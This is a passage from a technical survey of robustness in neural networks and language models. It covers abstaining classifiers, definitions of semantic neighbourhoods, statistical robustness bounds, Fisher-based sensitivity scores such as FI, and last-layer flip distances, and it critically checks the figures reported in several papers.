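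Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, objected that users of a classifier care about its answers rather than its scores. They proposed the confidence threshold and looked for the smallest m such that no answer with a margin of at least m changes. A bound on score changes also gives such a threshold. If every score changes by less than δ, the top score falls by less than δ and every other score rises by less than δ, so an answer with a margin of at least 2δ cannot change.

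The abstention version comes from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. They add one extra output, written ⊥, which means "no answer". For each ordinary answer i they compute a number Kᵢ, an upper limit on how fast its logit can change as the input moves. If j is the leading answer, the score of the extra output is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε]

This is the strongest rival's logit plus the most that logit could rise and the most the leader's logit could fall. The model abstains when y_⊥ is higher than the leader's logit. For example, if the logits are 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, and K is 1 for every answer, then at ε = 0.2, y_⊥ is 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 and the model answers A. At ε = 0.3, y_⊥ is 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 and the model abstains.

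An answer that passes this check can't change within a distance of ε. Two inputs that both pass with different answers must therefore be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would have both answers. Checking each answer at a radius of ε/2 is enough to make the classifier globally robust at ε.

If a model can abstain, its outputs along a sequence of inputs can go from "yes" to ⊥ (abstention) to "no" without a forbidden step, because ⊥ is compatible with every answer. But a model that always abstains also meets the requirement, and an attacker may still be able to turn a good answer into an abstention.

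Leino and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network classified 85.7% of the images correctly. Their network classified 77.0% correctly when abstentions were ignored, and 58.4% were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 36/255. The difference of 18.6 percentage points is the share of images that the network classified correctly but abstained on.

A globally robust model would probably have to abstain much more often on language than on images. Leino and colleagues want the abstentions to fall in the gaps between classes, where there are no real images, but one-token edits often leave no such gap. The two questions about Paris are both ordinary, yet a globally robust model would have to abstain on at least one. A confidence threshold doesn't solve this, because m would have to be higher than the margins of both answers, however confident the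 model was. Any useful global requirement for text needs a better definition of which texts are neighbours.

### Which texts count as neighbours

Many studies of language models take their definition of a neighbourhood from image research. They represent a text by its embeddings and include every point in a ball of radius ε around them. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that being in this ball doesn't correspond to having the same meaning.

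A ball around an input's embedding can include texts with a different meaning. For example, the embeddings of "good" and "bad" can lie close together because the words appear in similar sentences. A film-review classifier that is robust throughout a ball containing both words would have to give "the movie was good" and "the movie was bad" the same rating. The ball also leaves out some texts with a similar meaning. Robustness around "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice", but it does not guarantee the same rating for "an enjoyable thriller", which has a different structure and length.

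Most points in the ball correspond to no text, because a vocabulary is finite and the ball contains infinitely many vectors. If the answer changes at one of these points, the largest ball that passes the test must exclude that point, even if no real word farther out changes the answer. A simple fix is to test only the points in the ball that are embeddings of real words. Robustness over the whole ball implies robustness at those points, but the converse is false.

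This objection is more serious for some perturbations than for others. Typos and rewordings always produce real tokens, so the points between token vectors are irrelevant to them. Rounding errors and noise added inside the network produce vectors that match no word, so a ball is a reasonable neighbourhood for them.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose replacing distance with linguistic rules. A rule R turns a text into a set of variants, and an idealised judge (in practice, people or hand-made templates) rejects variants that don't fit the task. A model with accuracy p on the task is locally robust to R at a given text if its average accuracy on the remaining variants is at least p − τ, for some small τ. With p = 90% and τ = 5 percentage points, the model has to get at least 85% of those variants right. Since the test is whether answers are correct, a rule may change the text's meaning. For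 example, one of their rules negates the sentence, after which a good model should change its answer.

Their condition is an average, so a model can satisfy it while failing on some variants. A worst-case version would require the same answer for every edit that preserves meaning. Hiremath and Hiremath formally define such edits. They treat a prompt as having several possible interpretations z, each with a probability, and call an edit from x to x′ semantics-preserving if it leaves these probabilities approximately unchanged, so that p(z|x) ≈ p(z|x′). The interpretations are unobserved, so in practice someone has to judge whether a paraphrase qualifies.

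Restricting edits in this way also changes the chain argument. If every edit preserved the meaning exactly, no chain of edits could lead from "Is Paris in France?" to "Is Paris in Spain?". Texts would fall into separate groups by meaning, and a model could give one answer per group without contradiction. But if edits preserve the meaning only approximately, small differences can add up. If each edit can shift the interpretation probabilities by 0.01 in total variation, 100 edits could in principle change the meaning completely, and the answer would have to change somewhere along the way.

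### Averages over many inputs

Robustness can be averaged over the inputs a model is likely to receive instead of being required on every input. Zhao describes a measure called total statistical robustness, the expected value of PR(x) when x is drawn from a distribution of inputs. It averages over both inputs and perturbations.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, measures robustness with R_class, the share of inputs at which no allowed perturbation changes the answer. R_class averages over inputs but takes the worst case over perturbations, so it can be far lower than total statistical robustness. If every prompt has exactly one harmful edit among 1,000 equally likely ones, total statistical robustness is 99.9% and R_class is 0.

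Maloyan proves that R_class limits how often attacks succeed. If a model never gives an unacceptable answer to an unaltered prompt, an attack that makes only allowed changes must change the answer to succeed. No allowed change can do this on a share R_class of inputs, so the attack succeeds on at most a share 1 − R_class of all inputs. The proof doesn't cover prompt injection, where an attacker inserts new instructions into the text, because such an attack usually goes beyond the allowed changes.

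A second measure by Maloyan, R_stab, tracks how much the predicted probabilities change. It uses teacher forcing on one reference answer to compare the predictions after the original prompt with those after a perturbed prompt, and averages their divergence over the answer's tokens. It then takes the highest average among the perturbations of each prompt, averages these values over prompts, and subtracts the result from 1. R_stab can understate important changes in long answers. The divergence at each token is scaled from 0 to 1, so even a complete change at one token adds only 0.001 to the average over a 1,000-token answer, although that token could change the rest of the text.

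The average shift limits how many inputs can shift by a large amount. By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and has mean μ, the share of cases in which it reaches a or more is at most μ/a. With a mean shift of 0.02, at most 0.02/0.1 = 20% of inputs can shift by 0.1 or more, and at most 4% by 0.5 or more. These limits can't be tightened without further information, because exactly 20% of inputs might shift by 0.1 while the rest don't shift at all.

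The implication for the remaining 80% of inputs depends on what was averaged. If the 0.02 is a mean of worst-case shifts, no allowed perturbation changes the prediction on any of those inputs by 0.1. If it is a mean of average-case shifts, each of those inputs could still have a rare perturbation that changes its prediction drastically. The inequality also doesn't identify which inputs are in the bad 20%, and someone looking for a weak spot can choose among them.

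### What a sample can establish

Nobody can compute these averages over all possible prompts, so researchers estimate them from samples. Suppose a tester tries 300 random edits of a prompt and none changes the answer. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

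This result does not measure worst-case robustness. A prompt of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about a million one-token replacements. A failure rate just under 1% would mean that almost 10,000 of them are harmful. If only one were harmful, 300 random trials would have about a 0.03% chance of finding it, while an attacker who tried every replacement would certainly find it.

The 300 trials must also be independent draws from the population that the claim is about. Edits of one prompt support a claim about that prompt. For a claim about prompts in general, the tester could draw 300 prompts and edit each one once. Testing 10 prompts with 30 edits each gives much weaker evidence. If one prompt in ten failed under every edit and the rest never failed, a sample of 10 would miss all such prompts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the tester would again see 300 successes.

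Estimating an average shift takes more data than the rule for zero failures implies. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the mean of 300 independent measurements is within 0.078 of the true mean. If the observed mean is 0.02, the true mean could therefore be almost 0.10. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about 18,400 measurements, though methods that use the observed spread of the scores often need fewer.

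In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) applied this inequality to a CIFAR-10 image classifier. For each of 100 images per category, they estimated the probability that a small random perturbation leaves the score for the image's category almost unchanged, then averaged the estimates by category. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The inequality gives a smaller error when the scores have a narrower range. They assumed that the scores are normally distributed and set the range at five standard deviations either side of the mean.

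Their error margin was 5%, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst categories, so their results can't confirm that airplanes are more robust than ships. The airplane images also showed only one type of aircraft, the Airbus A320-200, which they expected to score well because it appears in the training data. They point out that the guarantee holds only if the samples are representative. Izza and Marques-Silva add that any assumed distribution of inputs may be wrong, and that even under a correct one, unusual inputs are unlikely but still possible.

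A chatbot that shows only text adds another layer of sampling, because it can give different answers to the same prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that collects many answers before and after a perturbation, converts them to embeddings and compares the two sets. The test gives an effect size, which measures how far the distribution of answers moved, and a p-value, which measures how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance alone. It assumes that distances between embeddings match human judgements of similarity, so La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's point about "good" and "bad" applies here too.

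To measure how much sampling can miss, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen systematically searched image classifiers for the most confident answer that a given perturbation could overturn. The search found overturned answers with confidence margins 9.2 times as large as those found by sampling from a dataset, and 25.6 times as large as those found by sampling random inputs. Because the search covered all possible inputs, some of the difference may come from meaningless images that no user would submit. In one test on handwritten digits, they blacked out a 3-by-3 square in the centre of the image and looked for the confidence level above which this could not change the answer from "2" to "3". The search found the exact threshold within three hours, and it was three times as high as sampling had suggested.

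## Gradient-based sensitivity scores

Random trials easily miss a rare harmful change, and nobody can try every change to a model with billions of weights. Researchers can instead compute gradients, the rates at which an output changes with each weight and each input number. This takes a single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training. Sensitivity scores use these rates to rank weights, pixels or embedding entries by how strongly a prediction depends on them.

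### Scores built from one gradient

Let y be the model's top answer and ω a small perturbation of the weights, the input or the activations. If ω changes the logits by Δᵢ, the softmax formula gives

change in log p_y ≈ Δ_y − Σᵢ pᵢΔᵢ

In the earlier four-token example, A had a probability of 55.8% and B 33.9%. Raising A's logit by 0.01 increases log p_A by about 0.0044, and raising B's by the same amount lowers log p_A by about 0.0034.

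Dai and colleagues compare three established scores built from such gradients:

- The Jacobian norm is the length of the gradient of log p_y. For a single weight, it is the gradient's absolute value.
- SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient. Deleting a weight θ changes it by −θ, so the product estimates how much log p_y would change.
- A saliency map multiplies the gradient for the top answer by the summed gradients for its rivals. It gives a positive score only to numbers whose increase would shift probability from the top answer to the rivals, and zero to all others.

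The saliency map gives a pixel a score of zero if decreasing its value would damage the prediction, even though an attacker can decrease the value as easily as increase it. Dai and colleagues also object that the Jacobian norm and SNIP depend only on the top answer. This is only partly true, because the term Σ pᵢΔᵢ depends on every answer's probability.

### Why the Jacobian norm depends on units

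Suppose A's logit is the product of two weights, u = 2 and v = 1. A model with u = 0.2 and v = 10 would make the same predictions but have different gradients.

| Version | Weight | Value | Jacobian norm | SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | u | 2 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| First | v | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Second | u | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| Second | v | 10 | 0.088 | 0.88 |

By the Jacobian norm, v is twice as sensitive as u in the first version, but u is 50 times as sensitive as v in the second. Shu and Zhu point out in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that this makes comparisons across different parts of a network unreliable. For example, if an image's brightness values run to 255 and most weights are below 1, the relative sensitivity of image and weights depends partly on that choice of scale.

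The Jacobian norm has a clear meaning when the step size is known. If rounding moves u by 0.01, the gradient times 0.01 estimates the effect. In the second version, the same change to the model requires a step of 0.001, and the product of gradient and step is the same. SNIP always has this property because its step is the full value of the weight.

### The Fisher matrix

The scores so far describe the top answer. The Fisher matrix describes the shift in the whole distribution. Write gᵢ for the gradient of log pᵢ. Then

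G = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ,  KL ≈ ½ ωᵀGω

The product ωᵀGω equals Σ pᵢ(change in log pᵢ)². This is the variance in the earlier formula KL ≈ ½ Var(Δ), written in terms of the perturbation ω. If ω is the rise in B's logit, G is the single number 0.339 × 0.661 = 0.224, and a rise of 0.6 gives the same KL estimate as before, 0.040 nats.

A perturbation of an intermediate activation passes through the remaining layers before it reaches the logits. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the final vector h changes with that activation. Since the logits are z = Wh, the matrix becomes

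G = Jᵀ Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W J

The factor in brackets is the Fisher matrix for the logits. The factors around it convert a change in the activation into a change in the logits. Mathematicians call the result a pullback, because it carries a measure of distance between outputs back to the activations.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared measured KL with the KL predicted by the formula, which has no adjustable constant. Picozzi perturbed activations a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted KL had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This is good evidence that the formula works for small activation perturbations, but Picozzi did not run the same check on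 weights.

Many directions have no first-order effect on the prediction. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) applies the pullback to a prompt's embeddings. In Qwen3-0.6B, each token's embedding has 1,024 numbers, so a nine-token message has 9,216. The model computes its next-token prediction from a single final vector of 1,024 numbers, so at least 8,192 independent directions leave the prediction unchanged to first order.

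An exact G needs a gradient for every token in the vocabulary, unless the software computes only its product with a given ω. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *FISHER-IRG*, keep only the most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and store one column per retained token, √pᵢ gᵢ, instead of the full matrix. The accuracy of this approximation depends on how much probability the discarded tokens had and how large their gradients were. In one of Picozzi's analyses, the 512 most probable tokens held 90% of the probability on average, so the discarded 10% was not negligible.

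For a known perturbation, ½ωᵀGω doesn't depend on units. Changing the units so that u becomes 0.2 makes its gradient ten times larger and the equivalent step ten times smaller, so the two changes cancel. Unlike the FI measure described next, the formula also retains the size of the effect. Picozzi used it to predict the effect of switching off one feature at a time in Pythia-410M. Each feature was a direction in the activations that a separate network had learned to pick out. Across 303 tests on 57 features, the predicted KL had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL, compared with 0.896 for how strongly each feature was active.

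### The FI measure

FI stands for first-order local influence. Shu and Zhu devised it for image classifiers, and Dai and colleagues adapted it to language models. (Their preprint sometimes expands FI as "Fisher information", which normally means G itself.)

Imagine every output distribution that the model can produce as ω varies. Together they form a curved surface, which Dai and colleagues call the perturbation manifold. For a small ω, the distance moved along this surface is √(ωᵀGω), or about √(2 KL). FI is the squared change in log p_y divided by the squared distance moved, in the direction where this ratio is largest:

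FI = max over ω of (g_y · ω)² / ωᵀGω

When G has an inverse, the maximum has a closed form. Substituting v = G^½ω turns the denominator into the ordinary squared length of v and the numerator into the square of (G^−½g_y) · v. The ratio is largest when v points along G^−½g_y, which gives

FI = g_yᵀ G⁻¹ g_y

In practice G rarely has an inverse. With K possible answers it is a sum of K terms, and because the probabilities add up to one, its rank is at most K − 1. For a model with a billion weights answering a four-option question, at most three independent directions affect the probabilities to first order. In every other direction both the numerator and the denominator are zero. Shu and Zhu discard those directions with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts G only where it isn't zero. They compute it from a table with one column √pᵢ gᵢ per answer, which avoids building the billion-by-billion matrix.

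For a single weight, the calculation is one number divided by another. For a pixel, which has three colour values, it involves a 3-by-3 matrix. On Qwen2-VL-7B, which takes images and text as input, Dai and colleagues found that scoring one image took 0.38 seconds with FI and 0.19 seconds with the Jacobian norm.

Shu and Zhu prove that FI stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, including every rescaling like the one above. This property, called reparametrisation invariance, holds for the exact formula. Software often adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to G to stabilise its inverse, which makes the result depend on the units again. Picozzi added such a term while computing directions in activation space, then repeated the calculation after a change of coordinates. The results agreed to about 12 decimal places when the added term was converted to the new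 coordinates. When the identity matrix was added without this conversion, the typical difference was larger than the original vector.

Dai and colleagues use only the answers relevant to a task as classes, such as the letters A to D, and define their probabilities to add up to one. For longer texts, they calculate FI for each generated token, averaged over different versions of the preceding text. They then average over the first L tokens or give each further token less weight. Their experiments used ten sampled responses per prompt and an L of 5, so the score describes only the opening of an answer.

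### What FI leaves of the gradient

For one weight, let sᵢ be the rate at which log pᵢ changes. The formula becomes

FI = s_y² / Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ²

Making the weight's effect a thousand times weaker divides every sᵢ by a thousand and both parts of the fraction by a million. The size of the gradient cancels completely, as the four-token example shows when A is the top answer:

| Perturbation | Rate of change of log p_A | Σ pᵢsᵢ² | FI |
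|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A's logit | 0.442 | 0.247 | 0.79 |
| Raise B's logit | −0.339 | 0.224 | 0.51 |
| Raise C's logit | −0.076 | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| Raise B's logit, 1,000 times weaker | −0.000339 | 0.000000224 | 0.51 |

The last perturbation scores six times as high as raising C's logit, although its effect on log p_A is more than 200 times smaller. Rearranging the formula shows what remains once size has cancelled. Let r be the correlation, weighted by the probabilities, between the sᵢ and a variable that is 1 for the top answer and 0 for the others. Then

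FI = r² × (1 − p_y) / p_y

The factor r² is 1 when all the rivals gain or lose in the same proportion, and smaller when the perturbation mostly moves probability among the rivals. Since r² cannot exceed 1, the other factor, which depends only on the model's confidence, is an upper bound on FI. This bound is 0.11 when p_y = 0.9 and 2.33 when p_y = 0.3. Dai and colleagues use two cases close to these to argue that FI detects instability that the Jacobian norm misses. The bound does reflect the difference between the cases, but so does p_y, which can be computed without gradients.

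With only two classes, each class has only one rival, so r² is always 1 and every weight that affects the output for a given input gets the same score. Dai and colleagues suggest studying toxic output by sorting tokens into two classes, "neutral" and "notorious", but exact FI could not rank weights in that setting.

The same thing happens with more classes if the perturbation has enough degrees of freedom. Ten probabilities can change in nine independent ways. Perturbing a whole image, with its hundreds or thousands of values, can normally produce all nine, including the one with r² = 1. The FI of the image is then (1 − p_y)/p_y.

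Shu and Zhu's results fit this. When they perturbed whole CIFAR-10 test images, FI for a ResNet50 classifier had a 95th percentile of 0.678 and a maximum of 3.579, which would correspond to predicted-class probabilities of 60% and 22%. They found similar patterns when they perturbed all of the weights instead, as the formula predicts, because both perturbations reach the same upper limit. To look for unusual training images, they used the true label instead of the prediction. FI would then have been e^loss − 1, where the loss is −log p_true, so ranking images by FI would be the same as ranking them by their ordinary training loss.

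The preprint by Dai and colleagues maps the pixel scores for a four-option question about which organism in a picture of an ocean food web is a decomposer. Qwen-VL gave "bat star" 72% and "kelp" 28%. Scores in the background ranged from 0 to 1, and some near the organisms reached 4.9. Almost every pixel should have the same score, however, because a colour pixel has three values and four answer probabilities can change in three independent ways.

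At 72% the ceiling is 0.28/0.72 = 0.39. A score of 4.9 is impossible at any confidence, because the top answer among four has a probability of at least 25%, which makes the ceiling at most 3. The normalisation described in the preprint doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the four probabilities add up to one by definition and the two reported ones already do. If the software had used each letter's raw probability among all tokens, the ceiling would be 1/p_y, and 4.9 would require a raw probability of at most 20%. The map might also show sums over patches of pixels, since the masked areas are called patches in the preprint and pixels in the published version. Dropping small values from the inverse could make the scores vary, but only by lowering them.

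### Tests on pixels and embeddings

Whatever the software computed, its rankings did find harmful places to perturb. In the food-web example, masking the ten highest-scoring positions changed the answer to "kelp", with 57%. Dai and colleagues then masked ten pixels per image on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about pictures. In a second test, on MMLU, they perturbed the top 0.1% of a text model's embedding dimensions in the direction that lowers log p_y fastest. Averaged over four categories of question, the accuracies in percent were:

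| Perturbed positions | Qwen-VL, pixels | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pixels | Pythia-1B, embeddings | Qwen2.5-3B, embeddings | Qwen2.5-7B, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 93.1 | 29.0 | 76.7 | 82.3 |
| Random | 73.2 | 92.8 | 28.8 | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| SNIP | – | – | 26.2 | 66.9 | 74.6 |
| Saliency map | 70.5 | 79.0 | 25.1 | 62.7 | 74.5 |
| Jacobian norm | 69.1 | 77.9 | 24.5 | 62.3 | 74.6 |
| FI | 45.2 | 75.9 | 24.0 | 60.8 | 73.7 |

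Choosing positions by any gradient score usually lowered accuracy far more than choosing them at random. On Qwen2.5-7B, FI lowered accuracy by 8.1 points more than random choice, but by only 0.8 points more than the saliency map. Accuracy was lowest with FI in all 12 combinations of text model and subject, so its small advantage may be real, but the published comparison has no error bars. The Pythia-1B results are weak evidence either way, because the model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

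Dai and colleagues also tested smaller Pythia models, where FI did not always perform best. On business questions, Pythia-70M's accuracy fell to 0.2% with the saliency map and to 11.0% with FI. By their criterion, lower accuracy means better identification, yet they describe the saliency result as a sign of instability.

On images, the gap between FI and the other scores is large only for Qwen-VL. Masking the pixels picked by the Jacobian norm raised that model's accuracy in two categories. In a fifth category, which appears only in the preprint, masking those pixels lowered accuracy slightly more than masking the ones FI picked. The results for newer models need checking, because at least some of the numbers are probably copying errors. The published table lists a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL whose accuracies on unaltered images are identical to the 7-billion-parameter model's in all four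 categories. On reasoning about functions, the two models also have identical results for all three gradient scores.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the prompt affects the sensitivity of an image. In the food-web example, telling the model to consider every detail raised the FI scores, and telling it to focus on entities and relationships lowered them. Masking two pixels still changed the answer under the more cautious prompt. Any prompt that lowers the model's confidence also raises the maximum possible FI score for every pixel, so the shift in scores need not mean that the model treated pixels differently.

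### Tests on weights

FI is the sensitivity score used in the earlier example, where zeroing 1% of a Qwen2.5 model's weights did more damage than zeroing a random 5%. On MMLU questions, zeroing the 2–3% of Qwen2-7B's weights with the highest FI reduced performance by up to 75%. Dai and colleagues also tested open-ended instructions, with a judge comparing the answers to those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing 10% of Llama2-7B's weights lowered its win rate from 42% to 0% when the weights were selected by FI, and to 19% when they were selected at random.

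The advantage was less consistent when fewer weights were removed. At 6%, Llama3-8B won 40% of comparisons after FI-guided removal and 38% after random removal. The random baseline for Llama2-13B was also erratic, with a win rate of 34% with 8% of the weights removed, 42% with 10% and 8% with 12%. The largest gap between FI-guided and random removal on that model depends on the 42% figure.

These tests compare FI only with random removal, not with the Jacobian norm, SNIP or deleting the largest weights, so they don't show that FI is the best way to find important weights.

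FI ignores gradient size but still finds damaging weights, possibly because it tends to select weights in groups. In the feed-forward part of the last layer, only the final position affects the next token. Every weight leading into the same output unit changes the prediction through that unit alone, so sᵢ has the same pattern for all of them and differs only in size. Size cancels in FI, so they all get the same score. Deleting the top 1% would then remove whole units, whereas random removal takes about 1% of the weights leading into each unit. A fairer baseline would delete randomly chosen whole units. In earlier layers, several positions contribute, so the scores need not be equal.

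Dai and colleagues also used FI to protect weights during model merging. They combined Qwen2.5-Math-7B with HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model derived from the same base. If a weight was among the top k% by FI in only one parent, the merged model kept that parent's value. They tried values of k from 1 to 10 and chose among them using separate validation questions.

| Merging method | Math, without → with protection | Health, without → with protection |
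|---|---|---|
| Average of the two weights | 53.4% → 54.3% | 51.4% → 52.2% |
| Task arithmetic (adds both parents' changes to the base) | 57.7% → 57.3% | 59.7% → 59.8% |
| TIES (drops some changes, then keeps the larger of the two) | 56.5% → 58.3% | 59.6% → 60.6% |

The parents scored 61.6% on mathematics and 72.4% on health, so merging lowered scores far more than protection raised them. The TIES figures are for protection at the step that drops changes. Protection at the later step raised the average of the two subjects by only 0.3 points. The study does not compare this method with protecting random weights or weights chosen by another score, so some of the gain could come from keeping any few percent of one parent's weights intact.

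### What a first-order score leaves out

A gradient describes an infinitesimally small step, but deleting a weight changes it by its full value, and replacing a word moves an embedding a long way. To measure how much this matters, Cavanagh and colleagues made 50 versions of each of 200 customer messages to a fictional bank, replacing one token with a near neighbour each time. They then compared Fisher distances with the actual change in the next-token distribution. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average rank correlation within each group of messages was 0.40 when they used the Fisher matrix at one of the two prompts, 0.56 when they averaged over both, and 0.84 when they added up the distance at several points along the straight line between them. For GPT-2, the correlations were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.91. Euclidean distance had a correlation of 0.21 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.15 for GPT-2.

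The single-point score fails because sensitivity changes along the line. Near the middle, where the embeddings correspond to no real token, the local Fisher length was typically about 1.6 times its value at the ends in Qwen3 and about four times in GPT-2. When Cavanagh and colleagues ranked edits of an original message using only the matrix at that message, the correlation for Qwen3 was 0.218, hardly better than the 0.214 for Euclidean distance. Adding up the local lengths at points along the line works much better, but takes more computation than running the edited prompt and measuring the KL divergence directly.

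The local prediction becomes less accurate even for modest steps. Picozzi compared two activation changes with the same intended effect, one carefully chosen and one along the plain gradient, and used G to predict how much less the chosen one would disturb other outputs. The measured advantage was 92% of the predicted one at the smallest of three preset sizes, 86% at the middle size and 76% at the largest.

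Scores for separate weights also leave out interactions. Suppose changes to two weights each raise B's logit by 0.3. Either change alone produces a KL of 0.010, but together they produce 0.042, about twice the sum. If one change raises the logit and the other lowers it by the same amount, together they produce a KL of zero. The off-diagonal entries of the full matrix G account for these interactions. But even the full Fisher matrix can't detect backup pathways from the original weights. If a network uses the larger of two nearly equal signals, the gradient for the smaller one is zero, although deleting the larger one would make the smaller one essential.

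All these scores require access to the model's internals, and someone who can only send text to a chatbot has no comparable way to rank its weights. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that FI doesn't work on models whose gradients are unavailable. They suggest influence functions, which estimate how training examples affected a prediction, as a text-only alternative, but the standard version of that method also uses gradients.

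## Moving embeddings and hidden states

A gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change to a vector, but researchers can also make a larger change and measure its effect directly. They run a prompt through the model up to some layer, replace one of the vectors there with a slightly different one, and run the remaining layers. Then they record how much the prediction changed, or whether the top token changed. By repeating this with larger and larger changes in one direction, they find the distance at which the top token changes.

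Some studies add a vector of fixed length to the embedding or hidden state. Others rotate the original vector by a fixed angle towards a chosen direction without changing its length. Rotation suits language models because most layers rescale their input before using it, so direction matters more than length. A 30° rotation moves the tip of the vector by about half the vector's length (2 sin 15° ≈ 0.52).

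### The exact distance to a flip at the last layer

At the last layer the flip distance has a formula. As before, a step Δh changes the logit gap between the leading token a and a rival b by (wₐ − w_b)·Δh, where wₐ and w_b are the two tokens' output vectors. Among all steps of a given length, the one pointing from wₐ towards w_b closes the gap fastest, at a rate of ‖wₐ − w_b‖ per unit of length. The rival therefore catches up after a distance of

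(zₐ − z_b) / ‖wₐ − w_b‖

With a gap of 0.5 and a norm of 2, the distance is 0.25. This result is exact because the logits are linear in h and softmax preserves their order.

A token ranked below the runner-up can need a smaller change in the hidden state to overtake the top token. If a third token's logit is 0.6 below the top token's and their output vectors differ by a vector of norm 3, the two tie once the hidden state moves 0.6/3 = 0.20 in the direction of that difference. The flip distance is the smallest such value over all tokens other than the top one.

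When the top token has a high probability, the final hidden state must move at least a certain distance before the prediction changes. If the top token has a probability of 99%, no other token can have more than 1%, so the top token's logit is higher than any other by at least log 99, or about 4.6. If its output vector is also within a distance of 2 of every other token's, the hidden state must move at least about 2.3 to change the prediction.

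The formula describes a step in the worst direction. A random step usually has only a small component in that direction, so it has to be much longer to flip the prediction. Most models also rescale h to a roughly fixed length just before this stage, so some of the steps the formula allows can't occur.

### The token constraint bound

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a different safety margin for h, the token constraint bound (TCB):

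TCB = ε / ‖J‖,  ‖J‖² = Σᵢ oᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²

J contains the rate at which each token's probability changes with each number in h, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of these rates. μ is the average of the output vectors, weighted by probability. To first order, moving h by less than the TCB changes the vector of probabilities by less than ε in Euclidean norm.

The TCB formula contains no condition for one token overtaking another, although Liu and colleagues describe the TCB as the largest perturbation the state can withstand before the leading prediction changes significantly. They also set ε to 1 because only relative values matter to them. Two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so a change of 1 is close to the largest possible and far outside the range where a first-order formula is reliable.

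With only two tokens, whose output vectors differ by a norm of 2, the two measures can be compared directly:

| Logit gap | Top probability | Exact flip distance | TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5 | 7,800 |

When the top two tokens are exactly tied, an arbitrarily small shift can change the top token, but the TCB is 1.41. The TCB is six times the true flip distance at a gap of 0.5 and about 1,600 times at a gap of 10.

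Liu and colleagues intended the TCB to support their warning that a high probability does not guarantee stability. The warning is true in a limited sense at the last layer, where two states with identical probabilities can have different flip distances if the rivals' output vectors lie at different distances from the leader's. Liu and colleagues simulated this by moving the rivals' output vectors while holding the probabilities fixed, and the TCB changed in the expected order for 90% of prompts. This simulation tests the formula more than the behavior of any model. As the top probability approaches 100%, the TCB goes to infinity, so by this measure extreme confidence does imply stability. The warning applies more strongly to perturbations that enter at earlier layers, because later layers may turn them into a large Δh.

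On 309 varied prompts, the TCB of Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, 1/Σoᵢ², which is roughly the number of tokens sharing the probability. Its correlation with the margin was −0.40, so the TCB tended to be highest on the prompts where the model was least decided. When probability is spread over many tokens, no single probability can change much in absolute terms, but another token can easily overtake the leading one. On 360 prompts edited to produce confident predictions, the correlation with the margin was 0.62, so the TCB may be a usable guide to flips for such predictions.

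Liu and colleagues also used the TCB to choose prompts. In one comparison, prompts selected for low perplexity reached 70% accuracy, with a worst case of 40% under perturbation. Prompts selected for both accuracy and TCB reached 72%, with a worst case of 65%. This is the best evidence for the measure, but some related figures can't be right. For ambiguous MMLU questions, the paper reports an average margin of 1.5 and an average effective vocabulary of 1.01. A margin of 1.5 leaves the runner-up with more than a fifth of the leader's probability, and an average margin of 1.5 requires an average effective vocabulary of at least 1.4.

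### Plateaus at earlier layers

A change to activations at an early layer passes through all the later ones, so its effect has to be measured. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran two prompts, A and B, and took each prompt's last-token vector after the first layer. They replaced A's vector with each of 50 points on the straight line between the two vectors, and measured how far the last layer's output moved from A's original output.

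In models with random, untrained weights, the output moved almost in proportion to the mixture. Trained models behaved differently. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". As the mixture shifted from one to the other, Qwen2-0.5B's output barely moved, then jumped, then barely moved again. Janiak and colleagues called the flat parts stable regions, and later papers call them activation plateaus. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight, which they took to mean that both prompts lie in the same region. (Each curve is scaled by its own total change, so a straight line can still represent a small movement.)

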